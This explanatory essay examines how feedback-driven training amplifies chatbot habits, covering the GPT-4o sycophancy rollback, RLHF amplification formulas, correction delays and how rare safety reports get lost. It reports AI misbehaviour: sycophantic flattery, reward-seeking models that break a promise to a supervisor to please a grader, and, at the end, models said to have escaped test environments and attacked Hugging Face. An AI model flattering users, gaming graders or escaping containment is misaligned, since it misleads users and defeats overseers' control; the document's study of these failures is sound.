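In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two published accounts of the update.

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model. This time the changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information that ChatGPT keeps about a user) and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

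The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's own tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no launch test for it. The company weighed the good test results against a few people's impressions and decided to launch.

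The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

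OpenAI could observe all of this directly, but it was less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI had explained more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, how often the model flattered people before and after the changes, or results from retraining it without the thumbs signal. It is therefore impossible to say how much each change contributed.

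The formula shows how such a change could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, training on the primary signal alone reduces flattery to 27% of answers. If the thumbs signal gets 10% of the total weight, flattery falls only to 35%. If it gets 40%, flattery rises to 65%, even though the primary signal penalises it and still has more weight.

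The favourable A/B tests were also weaker evidence than they looked, because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the source of the new reward signal. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the model will then score better on a test based on the same kind of ratings.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models before launch.

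### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often. Converted to the β used here (theirs is the inverse), their result for a single prompt is:

change in the share of agreeing answers = s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here s is the share of answers that agree with the user before training. The numbers m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward / β) among agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average across all answers. The earlier example of warm and cool answers fits this formula. If cool answers score zero, s is 0.5, m₁ is 7.75, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.37. The change is 0.25 × 6.75 / 4.37, or 0.386, which raises the share of warm answers from 50% to 89%.

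The factor s(1 − s) is largest when a model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. A model that is confident of a fact and almost always corrects the user therefore has little sycophancy to amplify.

Strong training also makes the highest-scoring answers matter far more than the average ones. Suppose a model has one way of correcting a user's mistake and ten ways of going along with it, and it goes along half the time, using each way equally often. For nine of the agreeable answers, 55% of raters prefer the answer to the correction, but only 5% prefer the tenth because it is so fawning. The agreeable answers score about 0.11 lower than the correction on average, so a lab that checked only averages would expect training to reduce agreement. Very weak training, at β = 10, reduces it slightly, to 49.8%. But strong training, at β = 0.1, raises it to 87%,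 because it eliminates the fawning answer and makes the nine that raters slightly preferred more common.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user. They added a user's mistake to factual questions, such as suggesting a wrong answer or objecting to the model's first one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

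They then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Choosing the best of several answers can amplify even a tiny advantage, because it depends only on which answer scores highest, not by how much. If half of a model's answers are warm and warm answers always score slightly higher than the rest, the best of four will be warm 94% of the time.

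Since the reward models favored correction on most prompts, training on their scores would not necessarily increase sycophancy overall. In the study, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than one given only supervised fine-tuning. Choosing among answers is a convenient substitute for training. The researchers also explicitly told the model to agree or disagree when writing the 128 answers, so its ordinary answers might score differently.

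The paper also addresses Lambert's question of whether people should judge answers to their own prompts. It conjectures that the bias could be strongest when they do, because people who hold a false belief may prefer answers that support it. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this, but a lab could by asking users and outside raters to judge the same answers.

### From faulty scores to models that please their graders

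In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training amplifies sycophancy even if the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly. Earlier research focused more on reward models' mistakes. Training reinforces high-scoring answers, including those that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published experiments in which a larger reward model stood in for human judges. As training continued, the original reward model's scores kept rising, but the quality of the answers, as judged by the larger model, improved and then declined. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

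Later work has examined models that think about how to get a high score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward-hacking, or getting a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. A program that drives a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking. It behaves well in this case, but it might behave differently if it expected nobody to check.

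*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents claimed that an automatic grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. For another, they claimed the reverse. If both copies then used the quotation marks that the grader supposedly rewarded, the model was favoring the grader's criteria over users' preferences.

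The researchers repeated this with other coding styles and with OpenAI's leadership and EU law in place of users. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed much less during training when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership. The increase therefore seems specific to graders.

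A test of honesty produced a larger effect. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task by breaking the promise. According to one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time with the first set and 24% with the second, a difference of 16 percentage points. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 points.

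To check the method, the researchers trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, though it had trouble with the version trained to please users. The increase in o3 was weaker and less certain in some coding tests than in others. vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on the open model Olmo 3 for a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

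Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread, and tests it on several training set-ups. A related post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simplified model to explain why varied training might encourage reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, while a task-specific trick helps only on one kind. In this model, even a very rare tendency to think about reward can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

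Most of this evidence comes from automatic graders of code, so it supports only an inference about human feedback. A model that had learned to please raters might respond to its beliefs about their guideline as well as to their ratings. If those beliefs were wrong, the model could pick up a habit that raters had never rewarded.

### How this differs from the bullwhip effect

In a bullwhip effect, orders roughly match demand on average, but training can shift the average. If raters prefer warm answers by 55.1% to 44.9% every week for a year, their preference has no swings to amplify, but a model trained at β = 0.1 gives warm answers 89% of the time.

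The remedies also differ. A supplier that sees actual sales can stop reacting to exaggerated orders, but sending users' verdicts straight to the lab would not stop training from magnifying them. In the earlier example of three careless layers, removing the errors would restore the original 60% majority, which the same training would magnify to 98% instead of 89%.

Training can amplify swings too, but only when raters are closely divided. Suppose the raters' share alternates between 49% and 51%, and the lab trains a new model each time from the same evenly split starting point. At β = 0.1, the models alternate between 40% and 60%. The swing is ten times as wide, so the swing ratio is about 100. If the raters' share alternates between 58% and 62%, the models alternate between 96.2% and 99.3%. The swing ratio is then only about 0.6, which looks like attenuation, so it is a poor way to detect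 that training has turned a moderate preference into a near-universal habit.

Training magnifies sampling error in the same way. If raters like two styles equally, they will usually pick the first in about 47% to 53% of a batch of 1,000 independent comparisons. If a reward model reproduced the batch exactly, a model trained with it could use the first style from 22% to 78% of the time.

### Finding the stage that caused it

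An operator can find out which stage of training strengthened a habit by saving the model at several points during training and giving each version the same prompts. If 50% of answers are warm before post-training, 52% after supervised fine-tuning and 89% after reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning caused most of the change. If the share had jumped during fine-tuning, the example answers used in that stage would be a more likely cause.

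The next step is to compare the change with the raters' preference. The log odds of a share s are ln(s / (1 − s)), so they are 0.08 for 52%, 2.09 for 89% and 0.205 for the raters' 55.1%. Dividing the change in the model's log odds (2.01) by the raters' log odds (0.205) gives about 10. If the model had moved only as far as the raters' preference justified, the result would be about 1. This comparison is useful only if the raters' share is fairly precise. With 2,500 comparisons, the share is uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, so the true result could be from about 7 to 16.

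Sometimes a habit grows even though raters are evenly divided about it. It may have come from another reward signal, or it may tend to accompany something raters do like. If a model's most accurate answers also contain the most bullet points, rewarding accuracy can make bullet points more common in all its answers. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the habit will show whether the reward model scores the habit itself higher. As the fawning answer showed, the operator should look at the highest scores as well as the averages.

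Changes that are harmless on their own can cause trouble when a lab combines them, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight training runs. A lab can instead train four versions, one with all three changes and three that each leave out one. Before launch, at least one test should use evidence that wasn't used in training. For sycophancy, the lab could count how often the model corrects users who are wrong.

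### What it costs to hold the model back

A larger β reduces the magnification, but it weakens the effect of every preference, including the ones the lab wants the model to learn. The table below keeps the warm answers from before and adds a difficult question. The model answers that question correctly 5% of the time before training, and 80% of raters prefer the right answer to a wrong one.

| β | Warm answers after training | Right answers after training |
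|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the model accurately reflects raters' preference for warmth but still gets the question wrong most of the time. At β = 0.2, it almost always answers correctly and exaggerates warmth less than at β = 0.1. A moderate setting works here because raters prefer the right answer much more strongly than they prefer warmth. It would help less if raters preferred flattering wrong answers to correct ones they didn't want to hear.

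A more targeted option is to penalise one habit, such as agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction from the scores of such answers that would stop training from making them more common. With the β used here, it is β × ln(m₁ / m₀). For the warm answers at β = 0.1, the deduction would be 0.205, exactly cancelling their advantage. The penalty keeps agreement at its original level, so it does not remove sycophancy that was there before training.

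To use the penalty, a lab has to know when the user is wrong and needs a program that recognises agreement. Agreement can be hard to recognise when an answer only hints at it or selects facts that support the user. The model may also learn to agree in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their exact penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a program chose the best of several answers.

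Combining several reward signals can also limit the excesses of each, but every signal needs its own data and checks. If the weights must add up to 100%, each new signal weakens the existing ones. If the lab adds a signal without reducing the others, differences in the total score may grow, which has the same effect as lowering β. The lab therefore has to recheck the model's old habits whenever it adds a signal, even an unrelated one.

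## Finding where feedback arrives too late

After a lab finds the cause of a model's unwanted behavior, it still has to get a correction to users. Until it does, complaints about the old model can look like new evidence.

### Where the time goes

The delay between a user's reaction and a changed model has six parts. Labs publish few dates, so the table combines several cases, mostly from OpenAI.

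| Stage | What happens | Public example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The lab notices a problem and identifies it | GPT-4o's flattery was clear by April 27, 2025, after a rollout that ended on April 25 | 2 days |
| Vendor turnaround | The vendor schedules raters and delivers their work | Lambert's example of a smaller contract | 6 weeks, plus weeks of waiting in fields such as mathematics |
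| Review | The vendor and the lab check the ratings | None with dates | Unknown |
| Training | The lab trains a new model | GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026 | Probably over 5 weeks, including testing |
| Testing | Automatic tests, expert testers and A/B tests | OpenAI describes these steps but not their length | Unknown |
| Release | Users get the new model | The GPT-4o update and its rollback | 2 days and about 1 day |

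The vendor stage starts before anyone rates anything, so a lab should measure the delay from when it first asks for ratings. According to Lambert, vendors plan their raters' time weeks or months ahead, so a lab can't always postpone data collection. New customers may wait longer because vendors favor big or prestigious ones. Ratings can also become outdated after delivery if they don't fit the lab's training software.

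Some corrections skip most of these stages. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automatic monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. But even a simple fix can be slow if nobody notices the problem. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened some of GPT-5.2's thinking times on January 10, 2026, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting 25 days later, on February 4.

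### Ratings of answers the model no longer gives

Suppose raters compare answers that contain one compliment to the user with answers that contain none. If 60% prefer the answers with a compliment, the reward model learns to score those about 0.4 higher. Training on these scores then makes the language model more complimentary, until it writes answers with four compliments, which no rater has seen. If the reward model adds 0.4 for each compliment, it predicts that 84% of raters would prefer four to none, though most might find four ridiculous. The old ratings are still accurate, but they compare kinds of answers that the language model no longer writes.

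*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, gives a similar explanation for why reward models become less reliable at high scores. They learn from the initial model's answers, which mostly deserve low scores, and later have to judge much better ones.

Early developers dealt with this by collecting new ratings as the model changed. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared answers from the latest models, and researchers used those comparisons to train the next model. The researchers also gave workers several versions at once, taken from different points in training. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and the developers of Meta's Llama 2 typically repeated this cycle every week, and human evaluators found that it significantly improved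 the models.

Less is public about current models' schedules. Lambert describes a looser standard, in which raters should judge answers from the current model family but not necessarily the latest version. A lab with a six-week contract may have to keep buying ratings of a model it has lost confidence in. Ideal answers that people write from scratch don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the current model's output.

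*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, measures how well reward models predict preferences in newer data. The developers retrained their reward model each time a new batch of preference comparisons came in. On batches collected after their training, reward models predicted the preferred answer about 55–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model whose training included the batch of December 29, 2024 reached 74.2% on that batch. For interactive chats, the figures were 50–55% and 66.9%.

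Factors other than age may explain some of this gap. A reward model could do better on a batch because it trained on that batch, and the raters or topics may have changed between batches. A lab could isolate the effect of the model's age by having the same raters judge old and new models' answers to the same prompts in the same week.

People's tastes can change too. *Controllable AI* (2026) discusses a method that gives each comparison exponentially less weight as it ages. If the weight falls by 10% a week, a ten-week-old comparison counts 35% as much as a new one. The method limited the harm from drifting preferences in theory and in experiments, while a standard method that treats all comparisons alike got worse. But reducing the weight of old ratings can't supply judgments about answers that nobody has rated. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) addresses this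 by training the reward model as well as the language model, using comparisons between the updated language model's answers and its predecessor's.

Tests can also go stale when they are built from earlier models' mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, the new model made up facts 22.5% less often with web search and 9.6% less often without it. If those flags concerned earlier models' mistakes, almost any different model would do somewhat better on the same conversations. The improvement was probably real, since a separate test on subjects such as medicine and law showed larger gains. A fairer test would include conversations that users flagged after the new model came out.

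### Goblins

Soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to check for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

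After GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, 2026, users and employees noticed many more of these creatures. This time, OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the habit. To see whether training was also responsible, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

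This still didn't explain why goblins were spreading to other conversations, since the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. It attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

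OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also filtered training data that contained creature words and removed the faulty reward signal, though it hasn't published the date of the removal. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to mention such creatures or "other animals" unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

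The launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were 113 days apart, so diagnosis probably caused much of the delay. Breaking down the November figures by personality might have sped up the diagnosis, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the goblins were already concentrated in one personality. The rest of the delay came from the model in training. OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.5's system card for its release to developers on April 24, more than five weeks after retiring the personality.

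### A correction that has not arrived yet

GPT-5.5 started training shortly before OpenAI removed the reward, so the correction came too late for that model. OpenAI could tell this because it knew when training had started. A lab that lost track of the timing, as players in the beer game lost track of their beer, might have taken the new goblins in April as proof that removing the reward had failed, and added a stronger penalty.

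Unlike beer moving through a supply chain, a model's bad habit can multiply along the way, because a lab may train the next model on answers that contain it. But a lab can change a finished model's behaviour with little effort by adding an instruction. It should review that instruction when it retrains the model, or it may correct the same problem twice.

A lab can record which model each complaint is about and which model first includes each correction. If complaints about goblins come only from users of GPT-5.5, and the correction first appears in the next model, the lab has no evidence yet that the correction failed.

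### How delay makes a sensible correction overshoot

A simple equation shows why delay matters even when a lab measures a problem accurately:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−d)

Here x(t) is the gap between the model's behaviour and the lab's target in period t, such as how many percentage points more often the model flatters users than the lab intends. Each period, the lab corrects a share g of the gap it observes, and that observation is d periods old.

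Suppose an update makes flattery 10 points too common, and the lab corrects 80% of the observed gap each month, so g = 0.8. A negative gap means the model has become too cold. The lab in the last row of the table has the same two-month delay, but it subtracts corrections already on their way from the observed gap before ordering more.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
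| d = 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −7.6 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.9 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| d = 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |
| d = 2, subtracting pending corrections | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no delay, the gap quickly disappears. With a one-month delay, the lab sees the original 10-point gap twice and subtracts 8 points each time, which makes the model too cold. The lab then overcorrects in the other direction, but each swing is smaller than the last, so the gap eventually settles at zero. With a two-month delay, the lab subtracts 8 points three times and the swings keep growing.

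By a standard result, the swings die out only if g is less than 2cos(πd/(2d + 1)). This limit is 1 for a delay of one period and about 0.62 for two, so with a g of 0.8 the swings die out if the delay is one period but not if it is two. To avoid overshoot, g must be at most 0.25 for a delay of one period or about 0.15 for two.

Correcting more often can make the swings worse. If the lab kept its two-month delay but corrected 80% of the gap every week, d would be about eight and the swings would grow much faster.

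Subtracting pending corrections lets the lab fix the problem quickly without overshooting, but only if it can predict how much effect each correction will have. Labs often can't, especially when they combine several changes in one model. Smaller corrections are safer if the lab is unsure.

### ChatGPT's tone since April 2025

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's tone many times since it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's release notes and launch posts, and the rest come from press reports.

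| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 28–29, 2025 | GPT-4o | Less flattering, after the rollback |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, after complaints that it was too formal |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer by default |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Less preachy and overbearing |
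| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More personal, with fewer emoji |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More conversational |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Uses people's names again |

Over the first few changes, ChatGPT's tone seemed to swing back and forth. It was too flattering in April 2025, too formal in August and, according to some users, overfamiliar in November. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes OpenAI as saying that it changed GPT-5 "based on feedback that it felt too formal before". The equation could produce this pattern, but OpenAI's statements don't establish that GPT-5 was formal because the company had overcorrected GPT-4o's flattery. GPT-5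 was a new model, and its training differed in other ways.

Some changes had other causes or didn't concern warmth. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on October 3, 2025 that changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The aim was safety, and more than 170 mental health experts helped with it. Several of the 2026 updates dealt with caveats, teasers and formatting. OpenAI hasn't published measurements of each version's warmth, so we can't tell whether the swings grew or shrank.

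The clearest case of overcorrection involves users' names. In September 2026, some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every response with their name (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*). OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, one user said it hadn't used their name in six conversations. In December, OpenAI's Justin Bleuel announced a fix and wrote that "we, admittedly, overcorrected!"

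Bleuel said the company had given the instruction to "the previous model". GPT-6.2 may have inherited it and followed it more strictly, in which case the correction had become outdated, as ratings do. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. An instruction that was too strong from the start could also have caused the problem without any delay.

### Users who want different things

Complaints can swing from one side to the other because users disagree, even when the lab hasn't overcorrected. Suppose 30% of users want a warm chatbot, 30% want a cool one and the rest don't mind. If the chatbot is warm, only the second group complains, and if the lab then makes it cool, only the first group does. Nobody has changed their mind, and faster feedback would only make the lab switch back and forth more quickly.

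There is good evidence that ChatGPT's users disagree in this way. While OpenAI was making GPT-5 warmer, a BGR writer said in *AI Personality Changes* that they didn't mind its colder personality. A Vice reviewer preferred the less flattering ChatGPT and was wary of the chattier GPT-5.1. According to TechRadar, users initially found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic compared with GPT-4o.

A small share of users can also protest loudly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but many of its fans protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that number would be half a million people.

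These disagreements explain the steady complaints about warmth better than delay does. In *OpenAI's GPT‑5.1 (2025)*, the company acknowledged that people have "strong and varied preferences" and added more tone settings. Overcorrection may still have made some of the swings larger, especially if OpenAI mistook one group's complaints for the view of all its users.

A lab could test which explanation is right by having a random sample of users try several levels of warmth. If most are happy with a moderate level, the lab can keep it and make smaller changes in future. If no level satisfies most people, it needs to let them choose. But behaviour from one setting can still reach people who never chose it, as happened with the goblin references from ChatGPT's Nerdy tone setting.

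### When waiting helps

Some delay is useful because collecting more judgments reduces sampling error. A share based on one week's 100 judgments has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Averaging four weeks halves that error but makes the evidence 1.5 weeks older on average.

Smaller corrections have a similar effect. Suppose the model is already on target, and the lab sees each week's result without delay but with this 5-point error. If the lab corrects 80% of the apparent gap every week, the model's behaviour will continue to vary around the target with a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. If it corrects 20%, the standard deviation falls to about 1.7 points, although the lab will take longer to fix a real problem.

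Waiting can also show whether users dislike a new model or just dislike change. Even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can trigger a backlash, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) points out. Some complaints may fade as people get used to a new version, but TechRadar reported in March 2026 that users' anger over the loss of GPT-4o had never quite gone away. Long-term satisfaction also takes time to measure, however quickly a lab processes its data.

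Extra time before a launch helps only if the lab learns something new from it. Running the A/B tests of the GPT-4o update for longer would probably have produced further favourable results, but investigating what bothered the expert testers might have revealed the flattery before the launch.

A lab needs less evidence to restore an earlier version than to train a new one. OpenAI brought back the old GPT-4o quickly and could have reversed that decision if it had turned out to be wrong. A mistaken correction in training may take months to reach users, and the lab then has to wait until a later model to remove it.

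## Getting rare safety reports through

Waiting for more evidence makes sense when a lab wants to measure a common preference. But a single report may be the only warning the lab gets of a serious harm, and a feedback path that measures preferences well can easily lose that report.

### One chance in twenty

Suppose users have a million conversations with a chatbot and 100 of them are harmful, for example because the chatbot encourages someone to stop taking a vital medicine. Users, raters and classifiers together flag 5% of the harmful conversations. Reviewers have time to read 1% of all flags, which they pick at random. The expected number of harmful conversations they see is:

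100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05

The chance that reviewers see even one harmful conversation is about 4.9%. On average, they would see one for every 20 million conversations users had, 2,000 of which would be harmful.

The same path works well for a common preference. If users rate 5% of the million conversations and the lab reads 1% of the ratings, it has 500 ratings, enough to estimate the share of users who like the chatbot's tone to within about 4 percentage points. A lab that judged the path by this result would wrongly conclude that it also works for rare safety reports.

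In this example, reading limits detection more than flagging does. Reviewers would see five harmful conversations if they read every flag, but only one if the lab flagged every harmful conversation and they still read only 1% of flags.

Nobody outside the labs knows the real reporting rates, but underreporting is normal even among trained professionals. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. When staff didn't report an event, it was usually because they hadn't thought of it as something to report.

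A lab can also read conversations at random, without waiting for flags. But if one in 10,000 is harmful, the lab has to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### How an average hides a severe case

Even when someone reads a harmful conversation, an average score can hide it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to look for bad behaviour in ChatGPT conversations and score its severity from 0 to 7. Suppose a lab scores 1,000 conversations with each of two models. The first model helps one user plan a suicide, which scores 7, and does nothing else wrong. The second gives ten slightly repetitive answers, which score 1 each. The first model averages 0.007 and the second 0.010, so the first looks safer.

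Averaging across raters causes a similar problem. If one doctor among five raters recognises a lethal drug combination and scores the answer 7, while the others score it 0, the average is 1.4. A majority vote would record no problem. If raters instead score quality from 1 to 5, the lethal answer might get the same 1 as an answer that ignores the question. The lab should therefore count severe cases separately and have someone investigate each one, however few raters noticed it.

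### Flags on users' conversations

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when its software flags a possible threat of violence, trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a more thorough investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police. Users can appeal bans. OpenAI says it also uses what it observes to strengthen its models, but it doesn't describe any step at which a flagged conversation could delay a release.

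Even when software and employees flag a possible threat, company leaders can decide not to report it. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet their threshold for a credible and imminent threat. The company banned the account, but the user opened another. Eight months later, the user killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

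We can't know whether the police could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since lowered its referral threshold, so a user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing, and it told Canadian ministers that it would now refer such a case. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so we can't tell how many were false alarms.

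Flags also depend on what a lab has decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place, though some users emailed its executives about theirs.

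Safety researchers had meanwhile worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study heavy users, and suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. In a passage that the MIT Media Lab reproduces, the researchers say they weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small. Nothing came of the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A break reminder is easy to add and withdraw, so the evidence for it didn't need to be strong, though the objection about sample size would have been reasonable for a question of taste.

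### Raters

Project Lily's contractors have instructions to escalate safety concerns, but there appear to be no public figures on how often raters at any lab do so, how quickly anyone responds or whether the raters hear back. This gap is serious because raters read many conversations that no classifier has flagged.

Raters also have less protection than the lab's own staff. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects some employees who report dangers. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law doesn't cover contractors, even though labs often use them for safety evaluation and red-teaming (trying to provoke failures). Raters like Katya, who work through a vendor and don't know whose model they are judging, can't go to the lab directly.

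### Testers and other staff

Internal testers are much closer to the release decision, and their doubts can block a launch under the policy OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update. Red teams can also affect a release, because OpenAI lists their work among its safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch. In 2025, the blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception were used more to track progress.

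A safety report can fail even when it reaches the right person. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees told executives the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI took every safety concern seriously and had dedicated internal channels for them. But these employees had already reached people who could delay the tests and were also responsible for the schedule.

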